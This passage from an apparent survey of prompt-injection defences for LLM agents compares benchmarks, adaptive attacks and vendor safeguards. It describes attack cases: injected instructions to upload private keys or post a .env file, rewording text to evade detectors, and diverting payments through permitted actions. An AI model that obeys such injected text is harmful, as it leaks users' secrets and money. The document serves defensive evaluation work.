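A better model can avoid the second kind of failure. On travel tasks, FIDES completed 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. With the policies off, FIDES completed 23.7 points fewer tasks than the basic agent when both used GPT-4o, but only 6.3 points fewer when both used o1. Costa and colleagues list the 6.3-point difference among their main findings, but it measures only the effect of working with hidden variables and excludes every task that the policies would have blocked.

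Attacks also make an undefended agent less useful, because the injected text distracts it from the user's task. Under attack, the basic agent's average fell from 84.3% to 72.0%, while FIDES with its policies stayed at about 50%. This narrowed the gap between them from about 34 points to about 22.

### Counting the human's work

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that these comparisons are unfair to system-level defences. When FIDES refuses a call, the tests count the task as a failure, although in practice the software could ask the user to approve the call. The basic agent takes consequential actions freely, but a cautious company would require a person to approve each one. On this view, the usual comparison is between a FIDES agent working alone and a basic agent with unlimited human help.

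The paper proposes two measures that count this help. Let *v*(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that need a person's approval. For the basic agent, that is every consequential action. For an agent with labels and policies, it is only the calls that fail a policy check. A person may also endorse data, which replaces several approvals with one decision. For a benchmark of *n* tasks with runs τ₁, …, τ<sub>*n*</sub>, the measures are:

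- **human-in-the-loop load**, the total number of interventions in the runs that succeed, or the sum of *v*(τ<sub>*i*</sub>) over the completed tasks
- **task completion rate at *k***, the share of all *n* tasks that the agent completes with *v*(τ<sub>*i*</sub>) ≤ *k*

In Project X, the basic agent needs approval to email the manager, so the task counts as complete at *k* = 1 but not at *k* = 0. FIDES can send the summary without approval because the planner decided to send it before processing any untrusted text, so the task counts as complete at *k* = 0.

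The researchers compared four designs on AgentDojo. Besides the basic agent, FIDES and Prudentia, they tested a basic agent with labels and policies but no hidden variables. Prudentia builds on FIDES by telling the planner what the policies are, so that it can choose steps they will allow. The results below are for o3-mini, an OpenAI model released in 2025, averaged over five runs:

| Design | Completed with no help | With at most one intervention | With unlimited help | Total interventions |
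|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic agent | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| Basic agent with labels | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |

The usual method compares FIDES working alone, which completes 50.1% of tasks, with the basic agent given unlimited help, which completes 62.5%. FIDES therefore scores about 12 points lower. When both work alone, FIDES scores about 26 points higher. Labels help even without hidden variables, because the software can use them to tell which approvals it can skip.

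Whether this answers the objection about lost usefulness depends on what the user would otherwise do. For a bank that insists on approving every payment, the relevant comparison is at *k* = 0, where FIDES and Prudentia clearly save work. But many people run their agents with automatic approval. They already get the basic agent's 62.5% without being interrupted, though without protection, so for them the drop to 50.1% is a real loss that the new measures don't remove.

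The same paper's results for other models allow a stricter test. The next table keeps the comparison that the researchers consider unfair, with the basic agent receiving unlimited help and the protected agents receiving none:

| Model | Basic agent, unlimited help | FIDES, no help | Prudentia, no help |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 70.1% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
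| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

With GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, Prudentia working alone completed as many tasks as the basic agent with unlimited help. On this benchmark, a capable model that knows the policies can recover nearly all the lost usefulness. GPT-4o working alone did worse in Prudentia than in FIDES, perhaps because it could not handle the extra instructions. Even with unlimited help, GPT-4o completed only 56.3% of tasks in FIDES and 61.4% in Prudentia, compared with 72.2% in the basic agent. More approvals could not fix those failures, so the researchers' objection explains only part of the loss.

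The total number of interventions can also be misleading because it counts only those in completed tasks. With GPT-4o, FIDES needed the fewest interventions of the four designs, 7.8 in total, but it also completed the fewest tasks with unlimited help.

The researchers ran these AgentDojo tests without attacks. They assumed that a person would stop every malicious call, which would make all four designs equally secure. Earlier evidence about approval prompts suggests that people would miss many malicious calls. The assumption probably overstates the basic agent's security most, since that agent depends on a person reading every request. It also matters for Prudentia, where a careless endorsement can make a whole email trusted.

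Prudentia also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost about 0.4 US cents for the basic agent with labels, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. Most of the increase comes from the extra calls to the quarantined model and the planning steps. The researchers hadn't tried to reduce these costs. A few cents is little compared with the cost of a person's time, but a tenfold increase could matter to a company that runs millions of tasks.

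### Browsing the web with WASP

WASP, a benchmark that Evtimov and others published in 2025, tests agents that operate a web browser. It uses simulated versions of GitLab, a site for software projects, and Reddit, a discussion site. The user asks the agent to comment on a post or upvote it. The attacker writes text on the page that either states the malicious task directly or tells the agent to follow a link containing it. Combining 21 attacker goals, two user tasks and two kinds of injection gives 84 trials.

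To run Prudentia in WASP, the Microsoft researchers labelled the text of posts and issues as untrusted, and everything else on the page, such as buttons and text boxes, as trusted. Prudentia received a variable in place of each piece of untrusted text. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it diverted the agent from the user's task, even if the attacker didn't achieve their final goal. This is a stricter standard for the defence than AgentDojo's.

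| Model and site | Attacks that diverted the basic agent | Attacks that diverted Prudentia | Tasks completed, basic agent | Tasks completed, Prudentia |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, GitLab | 20.8% | 0% | 64.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o, Reddit | 47.2% | 0% | 36.1% | 55.6% |
| o3-mini, GitLab | 14.6% | 0% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| o3-mini, Reddit | 61.1% | 0% | 25.0% | 58.3% |

When run with two other models, o1 and o4-mini, Prudentia also stopped every attack and never needed a person's help. The basic agent needed between one and nearly four approvals per task on average. Both security and usefulness improved because the injected text, which often confused the basic agent, never reached Prudentia's planner.

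These are the best results for any system-level defence in the benchmarks discussed here, but the tasks suit the design well. An agent can upvote a post without knowing what it says, so hiding the text doesn't hurt performance. If the user had asked the agent to upvote the most helpful answer, the planner would have needed some information about the answers. The site also keeps its own buttons separate from its users' text, which made labelling easier than it would be on a page that mixes the two.

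### Tasks whose steps emerge along the way

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 60 tasks that involve shopping, managing software projects on GitHub, and everyday jobs such as paying bills. Each task requires the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, and each contains at least one third-party instruction that the agent should follow. For example, a shopping site might tell the agent to log in before checking out, and an agent that ignores every instruction on the page can't complete the purchase.

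Pairing these tasks with 28 attacker goals produces 560 attack trials. The tasks are also longer than AgentDojo's:

| Average per task | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---:|---:|
| Steps | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Available tools | 19.9 | 33.3 |
| Applications involved | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Li and colleagues tested ten defences and judged almost all of them either too insecure or too restrictive for real use. Neither repeating the user's request after each tool result nor putting markers around untrusted text provided enough security. Two injection-detection filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, mistook helpful instructions for hostile ones so often that utility fell almost to zero.

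The system-level defences mostly failed by blocking too much. Tool Filter and CaMeL rely on decisions made at the start, so they couldn't adapt when a task changed. Progent can update its rules, but its utility also fell sharply. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger number of tools, which made it harder for a model to write accurate rules.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark paper, reports that CaMeL scored zero for both utility and attack success with every model in Li and colleagues' tests. Dongol warned about this situation, in which a monitor is secure because the agent does nothing. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the utility score from the same trial.

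CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn may not be entirely due to its design. *AutoDojo* excluded CaMeL from its own trials on these tasks because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each setting. A fixed plan would probably fail on many AgentDyn tasks whatever the policies were, but the score doesn't show how much of the failure came from the plan and how much from the policies supplied with it.

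AgentDyn's attacks have the same weakness as AgentDojo's. By default, the attacker uses one general-purpose text that AgentDojo's developers had already published. AgentDyn is a harder test of usefulness, but not necessarily of security.

### A contrary result from agents that use a command line

*INFUSE*, an October 2026 benchmark by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, found that two system-level defences had little benefit, even for security. It tested agents on 40 computing tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up software. At each step, the agent writes a command for the Bash shell, a program that gives it access to files, software and the network. Attackers hide instructions in places such as source code, settings files and program output. In one example, an attacker uses a comment in a script to tell the agent to upload a private key.

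Nguyen and colleagues added two system-level controls and compared each with an undefended agent on the same 200 combinations of task and attack. A language model read each run and judged whether the injection had compromised the agent:

| Model | No defence | CaMeL-style control | Progent adaptation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
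| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Nine of the ten differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The exception was an increase for Progent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The defences also reduced utility. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 54.0% of tasks without a defence, 31.5% with the CaMeL-style control and 17.0% with the Progent adaptation.

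Meta SecAlign, a model-level defence, did much better. On 400 combinations, its training reduced the rate of compromise from 25.8% to 11.5% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and from 29.6% to 7.8% for one with 70 billion. In a separate test on especially vulnerable tasks, a prompt telling the agent to ignore all instructions outside the user's request reduced the average rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. That prompt would not suit AgentDyn, because the agent there has to follow some of those instructions.

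Nguyen and colleagues caution that their finding about system-level defences applies only to their own adaptations of those defences. Progent checks calls to named tools with separate arguments, but the INFUSE agent writes free-form shell commands, so the researchers had to split each command into parts and compare them with a list of what the task allowed. Checking a shell command is harder than checking a recipient's address, because a single command can start several programs and a permitted program can do many things.

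The CaMeL adaptation was further from the original. CaMeL's protection comes largely from a planner that never reads untrusted data. Nguyen and colleagues considered the full system out of scope and built a command filter with rules based only on the user's request. The model choosing the commands still read the attacker's text. The result is evidence against that kind of filter, but almost no evidence against keeping untrusted text away from the planner.

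The success measure may also disadvantage system-level defences. The judge model had instructions to label an agent compromised if it adopted the attacker's goal or acted on it, even partially. An agent that tries to upload a private key and has the command blocked could therefore count as compromised, although the key never leaves the machine. Unlike model-level training, which aims to prevent the attempt, a permission rule aims to make it harmless. INFUSE also includes programs that check for actual damage, such as a stolen file, but the comparison of system-level defences reports only the judge's ratings.

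This could help explain why adding a filter sometimes appeared to raise the attack success rate, since removing commands should seldom help an attacker. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was also unreliable. In a human-labelled sample, it missed 40% of the runs in which the agent complied with the injection. The attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without defences may also be too low. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the model scored well in their main trial because a spending limit cut its runs short, so they advise against treating that score as evidence that it resists attacks.

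The utility figures are poor even allowing for these problems. The rules blocked most of GPT-4o-mini's work and left the measured attack success rate almost unchanged. Allowing a quarter of the attacks would be a reasonable compromise if the rules also allowed most of the model's work. A developer who put similar permission rules around a command line could reasonably expect similar trouble.

### Why the results differ

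Much of the disagreement about usefulness comes from differences in the benchmarks' mix of tasks. Roughly a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks depend on fetched data, WASP has no such tasks, and every AgentDyn task requires replanning. A hypothetical defence that completed every task that doesn't depend on fetched data, and no others, would score 100% on WASP, about 79% on AgentDojo and 0% on AgentDyn. A company can learn more from the share of its own tasks that depend on fetched data than from a defence's average score.

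Even within AgentDojo, results vary by type of task in ways the averages don't show. FIDES's policies reduced its usefulness the most in banking and Slack, which have the largest shares of data-dependent tasks. In data-independent tasks, Prudentia completed up to 25% more tasks without help than FIDES did, because it avoided revealing text it didn't need. In data-dependent tasks, where the planner has to see the text, Prudentia cut interventions by a factor of up to 2.5, largely by asking for endorsements.

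Results also depend on how well the policies fit the tasks. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, CaMeL's rule for AgentDojo's payment tool allows a transfer only if the recipient comes from the user's own request. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because the recipient's details are in the bill. If a user asks it to repay Joe for a bouquet from a certain shop, the rule accepts Joe as the recipient but doesn't check the amount, so an attacker who plants a false price online could make the user overpay. A benchmark that contains neither case can miss both problems.

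The software around the model can matter as much as the defence. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked against their simple command-line agent and replayed them, with the same models and tasks, in Claude Code and Codex. Only 102 of 456 (about 22%) succeeded again. Some of that drop would occur in any repeat, because the attacks were chosen for having worked once and models' responses vary between runs. Even so, an attack success rate measured in one agent doesn't reliably predict the rate in another. A defence's results may also not carry over when researchers move it out of the agent it was designed for.

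## Trials in which the attacker knows the defence

Most benchmark trials use attack texts written before the defence existed. In an adaptive trial, the testers design or revise their attacks against a particular defence, and the results can be very different.

*AutoDojo* tested PIGuard, a trained filter that removes suspicious sentences from whatever the agent reads. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded when another model had six rounds to revise the injections.

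A fixed attack can also make a defence look effective when the model would have resisted the attack without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the standard injection in only 0.3% of cases with no defence, so the attack success rate would have been close to zero with almost any defence added. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) makes the related point that a low attack success rate is evidence of robustness only if the agent encountered the attacks.

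Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to defeat twelve published defences that relied on prompting, training or filtering. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. *AutoDojo* points out that none was a system-level defence, so the study does not show how well rules outside the model would withstand such attacks.

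### What an adaptive trial has to state

"Adaptive" has two meanings, which He and colleagues distinguish. Machine learning researchers often use it for an attacker who knows the defence, and security researchers for one who refines an attack through repeated tries. A trial can include either without the other. AutoDojo's attacker revises its injections but doesn't know which defence it faces, while the attack in the Progent test described below was designed for Progent but never revised. A report of a trial therefore has to state what the attacker knows about the defence, and whether the attacker sees the model's internals, its outputs or only whether each attack worked.

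Testers also have to state how many tries the attacker gets. AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard was 26.0% after two rounds of revision, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Nasr and colleagues argue that testers should assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day is not secure. A trial with a small budget can prove that a defence fails, but if the defence holds, the result applies only up to that budget. Testers should also tune their attacks to each defence separately, as *APEX* (2026) does.

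A trial's results also depend on how it defines success. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into fixed rules for tool calls. On its Slack tasks, the AgentDojo benchmark scored 10.5% of attacks on one protected agent as successful, although no malicious call that changed anything had run. A trial should count actions that took effect separately from those the agent only attempted.

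*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting an agent's utility under attack as well as without one, since a defence may stop an attack only by leaving the agent unable to act. For detectors, *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting both missed attacks and false alarms. A common summary score measures only how well a detector ranks hostile text above harmless text. One detector had a perfect ranking score on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks in another benchmark.

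### A small test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published an adaptive test of Progent, which checks tool calls against permission rules. Progent's developers had already attacked the model that updates its rules, and reported attack success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% with GPT-4o. Narisetty and colleagues wanted to know whether the defence would also work with a much weaker model.

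They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's rules. From each of three AgentDojo suites (banking, Slack and office work), they took the first eight user tasks and paired them with every attacker goal. They ran these pairs without a defence, with Progent under the standard attack, and with Progent under an attack aimed at the rule-writing model, the one part of Progent that text can persuade. They repeated the whole study three times and averaged the results:

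| Attack success rate | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Mean** | **25.8%** | **4.2%** | **2.6%** |

Progent reduced attack success about sixfold, and the adaptive attack did no better on average than the standard one. But the cost was high. The protected agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and it completed far fewer of the user's tasks while under attack:

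| Utility under attack | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Banking | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| Slack | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Office work | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| **Mean** | **45.2%** | **27.1%** | **25.8%** |

The adaptive attack's low score is weaker evidence for Progent than it looks. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording meant to persuade the rule-writing model made the agent less likely to obey. If so, the attack's own wording is partly responsible for the low score. They also tried only one template, and the averages rest on few successes. In banking, the standard attack succeeded in 4 of 216 attempts and the adaptive attack in 8. In Slack, the counts were 13 and 5 out of 120.

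The three runs of the study used the same tasks and the same attack template. Their close agreement shows that the measurement is repeatable, but it does not show that a different attack would also fail.

The office tasks can't be used to judge Progent's security, because no attack on them succeeded even without it. In a run that the researchers examined, the agent read the injection and just answered the user's question. Leaving that suite out raises the mean success rates to about 39% without a defence, 6% with Progent and 4% under the adaptive attack. Progent still reduces the rate about sixfold, but the remaining rate is higher than the published average.

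The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds agent-security tools based on this kind of defence and so has an interest in the result. They nevertheless acknowledge these limits and say that an optimised attack, or one that uses only permitted actions, could still succeed.

### Nine ways to protect a secret

A fixed rule appears to have performed perfectly in a much longer attack campaign. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine configurations of a chatbot with more than 20,000 attacks. The chatbot's system prompt contained three secrets, including an authentication token. An automated attacker, acting as the user, tried to extract them by sending ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and learning from the replies. The attacker and the chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters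 switched off.

The chatbot with no defence gave up its full system prompt within 25 rounds. The table shows when seven of the other configurations reached a leak score of 0.9 out of 1, the score for revealing all three secrets:

| Defence | Round of the severe leak |
|---|---:|
| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Security instructions in the prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
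| Ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Filtering the chatbot's output | None in 500 |
| All of the above together | None in 500 |

Short trials would have missed most of the leakage, because scores typically stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round. After 25 rounds, for example, the defence with rules at both ends of the prompt had leaked only fragments of its instructions.

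The output filter is ordinary application code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, they describe three runs of 5,000 attacks on each of the two configurations with the filter, which would make 30,000. The reported figure matches three runs on only one configuration.

The larger problem is how Deep and colleagues counted leaks. The filter and the program that scores the attacks both look for exact pieces of the system prompt. If the chatbot revealed a secret in an altered form, the filter would let it through and the scoring program would record no leak, so a result of zero was almost guaranteed. The result shows that the filter reliably blocks exact copies, but not how often the attacker obtained a secret in another form. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding a checker that compares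 meaning.

The defences that relied on the model also worked better together than separately. With every defence except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst score was 0.10, too low for any of them to have leaked an exact copy of a secret. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and their paper recommends the company's product.

### Why a known secret is easier to protect

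Even with a better scoring method, success at this task would be weak evidence that a defence can protect an agent that takes actions. The developer knows the token in advance, so a filter can check every reply for it. No user has a legitimate reason to receive the token, so the filter can always block it without making the chatbot less useful. The developer can even keep the token out of the prompt and let a separate service use it, as Deep and colleagues recommend, so that the model has nothing to reveal.

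The Project X agent has neither advantage. The confidential email isn't a known string, and the agent could reveal its contents in a paraphrase. The software can't block every message, because sending mail is part of the agent's job. Who may receive what also changes with each request.

### Fixed rules and detectors under the same attack

Narisetty and colleagues suggest that a fixed rule is harder to attack than a trained detector. A detector judges whether text is hostile, so an attacker can keep rewording the text until the detector gets it wrong. A rule that checks a recipient against a list gives the same result however the attacker words the email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as the difference between checking for a hidden malicious purpose and checking whether an operation is permitted.

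A fixed rule can still fail. In Deep and colleagues' test, the screen on user messages combined a model with fixed patterns for known attacks, and it was the first of the added defences to fail. A user can phrase a request in endless ways, so no list of forbidden phrases can cover them all. A rule is harder to defeat when it checks something the attacker can't reword, such as the account that will receive a payment.

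AutoDojo provides the best comparison so far. It attacked ten defences on 389 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals from AgentDojo, revising its injections separately against each one. These are some of the results with GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | What stops an attack | Standard attack | Adaptive attack | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | The agent's own model | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
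| PIGuard | A trained detector | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DRIFT | A plan, with a model judging departures from it | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | Fixed checks of rules that a model writes | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | Fixed checks of where arguments came from | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | A program written in advance, with fixed checks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

The results support the claim. Adaptation helped the attacker most against the detector. On all five models tested, it also more than doubled the attacker's success rate against DRIFT, which asks a model for a judgement while the agent works. The rate against CaMeL hardly changed on any model. The rate against Progent rose on three models, fell slightly on two, and never exceeded 7.7% under the adaptive attack.

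The adaptive figure is sometimes lower than the standard one because AutoDojo reports results only for newly written injections. A real attacker would use whichever text worked better, so Progent's true rate with GPT-4o-mini is at least 8.2%. While searching for attacks on Progent, AutoDojo also used a cheaper rule-writing model than in the final measurement, which probably made the attacks less effective. The trial is independent of Progent's and CaMeL's developers, but some of its researchers helped create PIGuard, DRIFT and ROPE.

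### Adaptive trials on harder tasks

On AgentDyn, whose tasks require replanning, AutoDojo found that Progent cut GPT-4o-mini's utility from 46.7% to 6.7% and still let 12.7% of adaptive attacks through. ROPE left utility at 43.3% and let 2.9% of attacks through. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ROPE kept attack success to 0.7%, but utility fell from 36.7% to 25.0%. ROPE's results suggest that checking the source of individual arguments can preserve more useful work than limiting the agent's tools, although a trial by researchers unconnected to ROPE would be more convincing.

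A November 2026 trial reached a less favourable conclusion about system-level defences. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPI*, converted existing tests of agents' usefulness into security tests, and gave an attacking model up to 12 rounds to refine each injection. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email and payments, they found:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility without attack |
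|---|---:|---:|
| None | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 25.0% | 80.4% |
| DRIFT | 22.9% | 70.5% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 33.7% |

None of the eight defences tested combined strong security with high utility. DRIFT was barely more secure than simple markers and reduced utility more. CaMeL stopped every attack but also prevented the agent from doing most of its work. On one set of command-line tasks, the agent completed none with CaMeL in place.

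The trial's method may have made DRIFT look worse and CaMeL look better than they are. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent requested the malicious call, even if a defence blocked the call before it ran. They also had trouble delivering injections to CaMeL, so they may have recorded no successful attacks against it partly because the agent never properly encountered some of them.

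### Harm through permitted actions

An attacker who can't get around a rule can still look for harm that the rule allows. In the *NOMOS* trial, no attack that the benchmark counted as successful led to a malicious action in banking. But attackers diverted payments to other people the user had paid before, because the rules accepted known payees. In nine office-work runs, the agent deleted things on an attacker's orders. The benchmark counted neither kind of harm in its score, because it checked only for the goals its developers had specified.

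Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in attacks on AppWorld. Attacks that altered an action the agent already planned to take, such as changing the amount of a payment request, succeeded more often than attacks that added a new action. *AGATE* (2026) describes another version of the problem, in which each operation is legitimate but the sequence does harm. A rule that examines one call at a time can't detect this.

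Attackers have more opportunity when the user leaves the choice of action to text that the agent reads. In AutoDojo's trial with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, adaptive attacks on Progent succeeded in 5 of the 24 cases of this kind (20.8%), compared with fewer than 4% of the others. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the result is consistent with the to-do list problem, in which an attacker only has to add an item.

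Testers can measure what a fixed rule lets an attacker do without searching for persuasive wording. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) includes in its threat model an attacker whose instructions the model always obeys. Under this assumption, testers only need to find which harmful tool calls the rule permits, and the result holds for any wording and any number of attempts. This method does not work for a detector, because its decision depends on the wording.

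*Sapien* (2026) applies the same assumption to rules that can depend on an agent's earlier actions. Of the AgentDojo attacks that these rules failed to prevent, tighter rules would have stopped only 1.8%. Another 82.1% depended on the meaning of an action, which a fixed rule could not judge, and in the rest the user had told the agent to follow untrusted text.

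## Deployed products and recorded incidents

An attacker can steal data by planting text for an agent to read only if the agent can access private data, is exposed to the attacker's text, and can send data out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. The Project X agent has all three capabilities, because it can search the whole mailbox, reads email from strangers, and can write to anyone. Removing any one of these capabilities stops the theft, however persuasive the attacker's email is.

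In its June 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum applies this advice to an email agent. A developer could let the agent read mail only from trusted senders, limit how much of the inbox it can open, or let it write only to approved recipients. Limiting the recipients interferes least with the agent's work in Project X, because the agent only needs to write to the manager. The Forum acknowledges that such limits can make agents less useful.

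### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the advice into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should do no more than two of these things in one session:

- process untrustworthy inputs
- access sensitive systems or private data
- change something or communicate externally

The last item in Meta's rule is broader than its counterpart in the trifecta because it includes actions that send nothing out, such as deleting files. Under the rule, an agent that needs all three must not work on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to supply some other reliable check.

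Meta illustrates the rule with three hypothetical agents:

| Agent | What it can do freely | What the developer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Search the web and use the traveller's private details | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only addresses that trusted sources returned |
| Web research assistant | Read any page, fill in forms and send requests | The browser runs in a sandbox with no logged-in accounts |
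| Internal coding agent | Use and change a company's production systems | Software filters what the agent reads according to who wrote it |

The travel assistant still reads strangers' text, holds private data and makes bookings. It satisfies the rule only because a person must approve each booking, so its safety depends on that person reading the request. The coding agent's safety likewise depends on correct records of authorship. A designer can use the rule to decide where to put a safeguard, but not to predict how well the safeguard will work.

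An agent may also change its abilities during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with web access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. The order matters, as it did in Dongol's comparison of early and late fences.

Many of the most useful agents need all three abilities. An email assistant that answers strangers has to read their messages, consult the user's calendar or files, and reply. A shopping agent reads web pages while logged in to the user's accounts. A coding agent may read public bug reports, use private code and publish a fix. Meta concedes that the rule fits some products badly, such as agents that work in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

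### Official and industry guidance

For agents that need the full combination, the usual advice is to limit what a successful injection can do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, gives this advice in the December 2025 post by David C. It recommends ordinary software safeguards around the model and monitoring for failed tool calls, which may be early signs of an attacker refining an injection. It also says a language model may be the wrong technology for a system if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

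The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the largest model developers, likewise recommends limits that text in the agent's context can't override. It favours adding detectors to these limits because fixed controls alone may not give the right balance of security and usefulness. It also points out that least privilege conflicts with how people want to use agents. Granting a permission for one task and revoking it immediately afterwards is safer, but people want agents for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

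OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to stop untrusted content from authorising consequential actions by itself. In one of its examples, which involves no attacker, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The payment rules may allow both the supplier and the amount, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. The guide recommends identifying the most serious action an agent can complete before an independent person or system has to make another decision. For this agent, that should be paying an approved invoice.

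The same guide describes a coding agent that finds an instruction in a repository to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The company's policies block both changes, and the agent can propose a fix but can't merge it into the product. It may waste time or propose something harmful, but the damage doesn't reach users.

### Safeguards on sale

Developers have put several of these ideas into products, though often as options that users have to find and switch on:

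| Safeguard | Mechanism | On by default | What it disables |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework | Provenance labels and policies | No | Tools whose policies reject the current labels |
| Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT | Limits on outgoing requests | No | Live browsing, agent mode, deep research and file downloads |
| Agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser | Fixed limits and supervision | Yes | Running code in the browser, downloading files and installing extensions |
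| Agent in Google's Chrome | A separate model that checks actions, plus site limits | Yes | Rejected actions, and sites unrelated to the task |
| Claude in Chrome | Scans of web content and a classifier for actions | Yes, in its main side panel | Rejected actions, purchases, permanent deletions and some kinds of site |
| Codex | Operating-system sandbox | Yes | Network access and writing outside the project folder, without approval |
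| Claude Code's sandbox | Operating-system sandbox | No | Shell commands' ability to write outside the project folder or reach unapproved servers |
| Claude Code's auto mode | A classifier for actions | Yes, on most individual and team plans | Actions that the classifier judges dangerous |

FIDES is the only entry that tracks provenance labels. Microsoft released it on 20 May 2026 as an experimental feature that developers have to add to their agents. In the release post, Microsoft describes an attack on an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. One public bug report ends with a fake system message containing instructions to read `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, and post its contents as a reply.

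1. The agent reads the report, which the software labels untrusted and public.
2. The model obeys the message and reads `.env`. The software allows this but labels the result private.
3. The model tries to post the contents. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the call or asks a person to approve it.

If the message had told the agent to overwrite a file, a different policy would have blocked the call, because the file-writing tool can't be called from an untrusted context. In Microsoft's own example, the agent has this tool so that it can correct obvious typos, but under the same policy it needs approval to correct one once it has read a public report.

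The example also shows how easily a developer can leave a gap. The post says the comment tool is unavailable while untrusted text is in the context, but the code sets only a confidentiality limit on it, so an injection could still make the agent post false advice in public. Microsoft recommends FIDES for agents that read outside content and have consequential tools, but considers ordinary tool calling sufficient when the worst outcome is a wrong answer.

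### Restricted modes and browser agents

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode removes one part of the trifecta, the ability to send data out. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for organisations with high security needs, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so an injected instruction can't make it send private data to an attacker's site by including the data in a URL it requests.

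Lockdown Mode protects users largely by turning the agent off. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, and data may still escape through connected apps. In company-managed workspaces, the mode doesn't automatically disable those apps, so an administrator must choose which are safe. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex.

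People who want an agent that acts on websites have to rely on narrower limits. In Atlas, OpenAI makes the agent pause on certain sensitive sites, such as banks' sites, until the user is watching. In an optional logged-out mode, the agent can't use the user's existing sessions. This keeps much of the user's private data out of its reach, but also prevents any task that needs an account.

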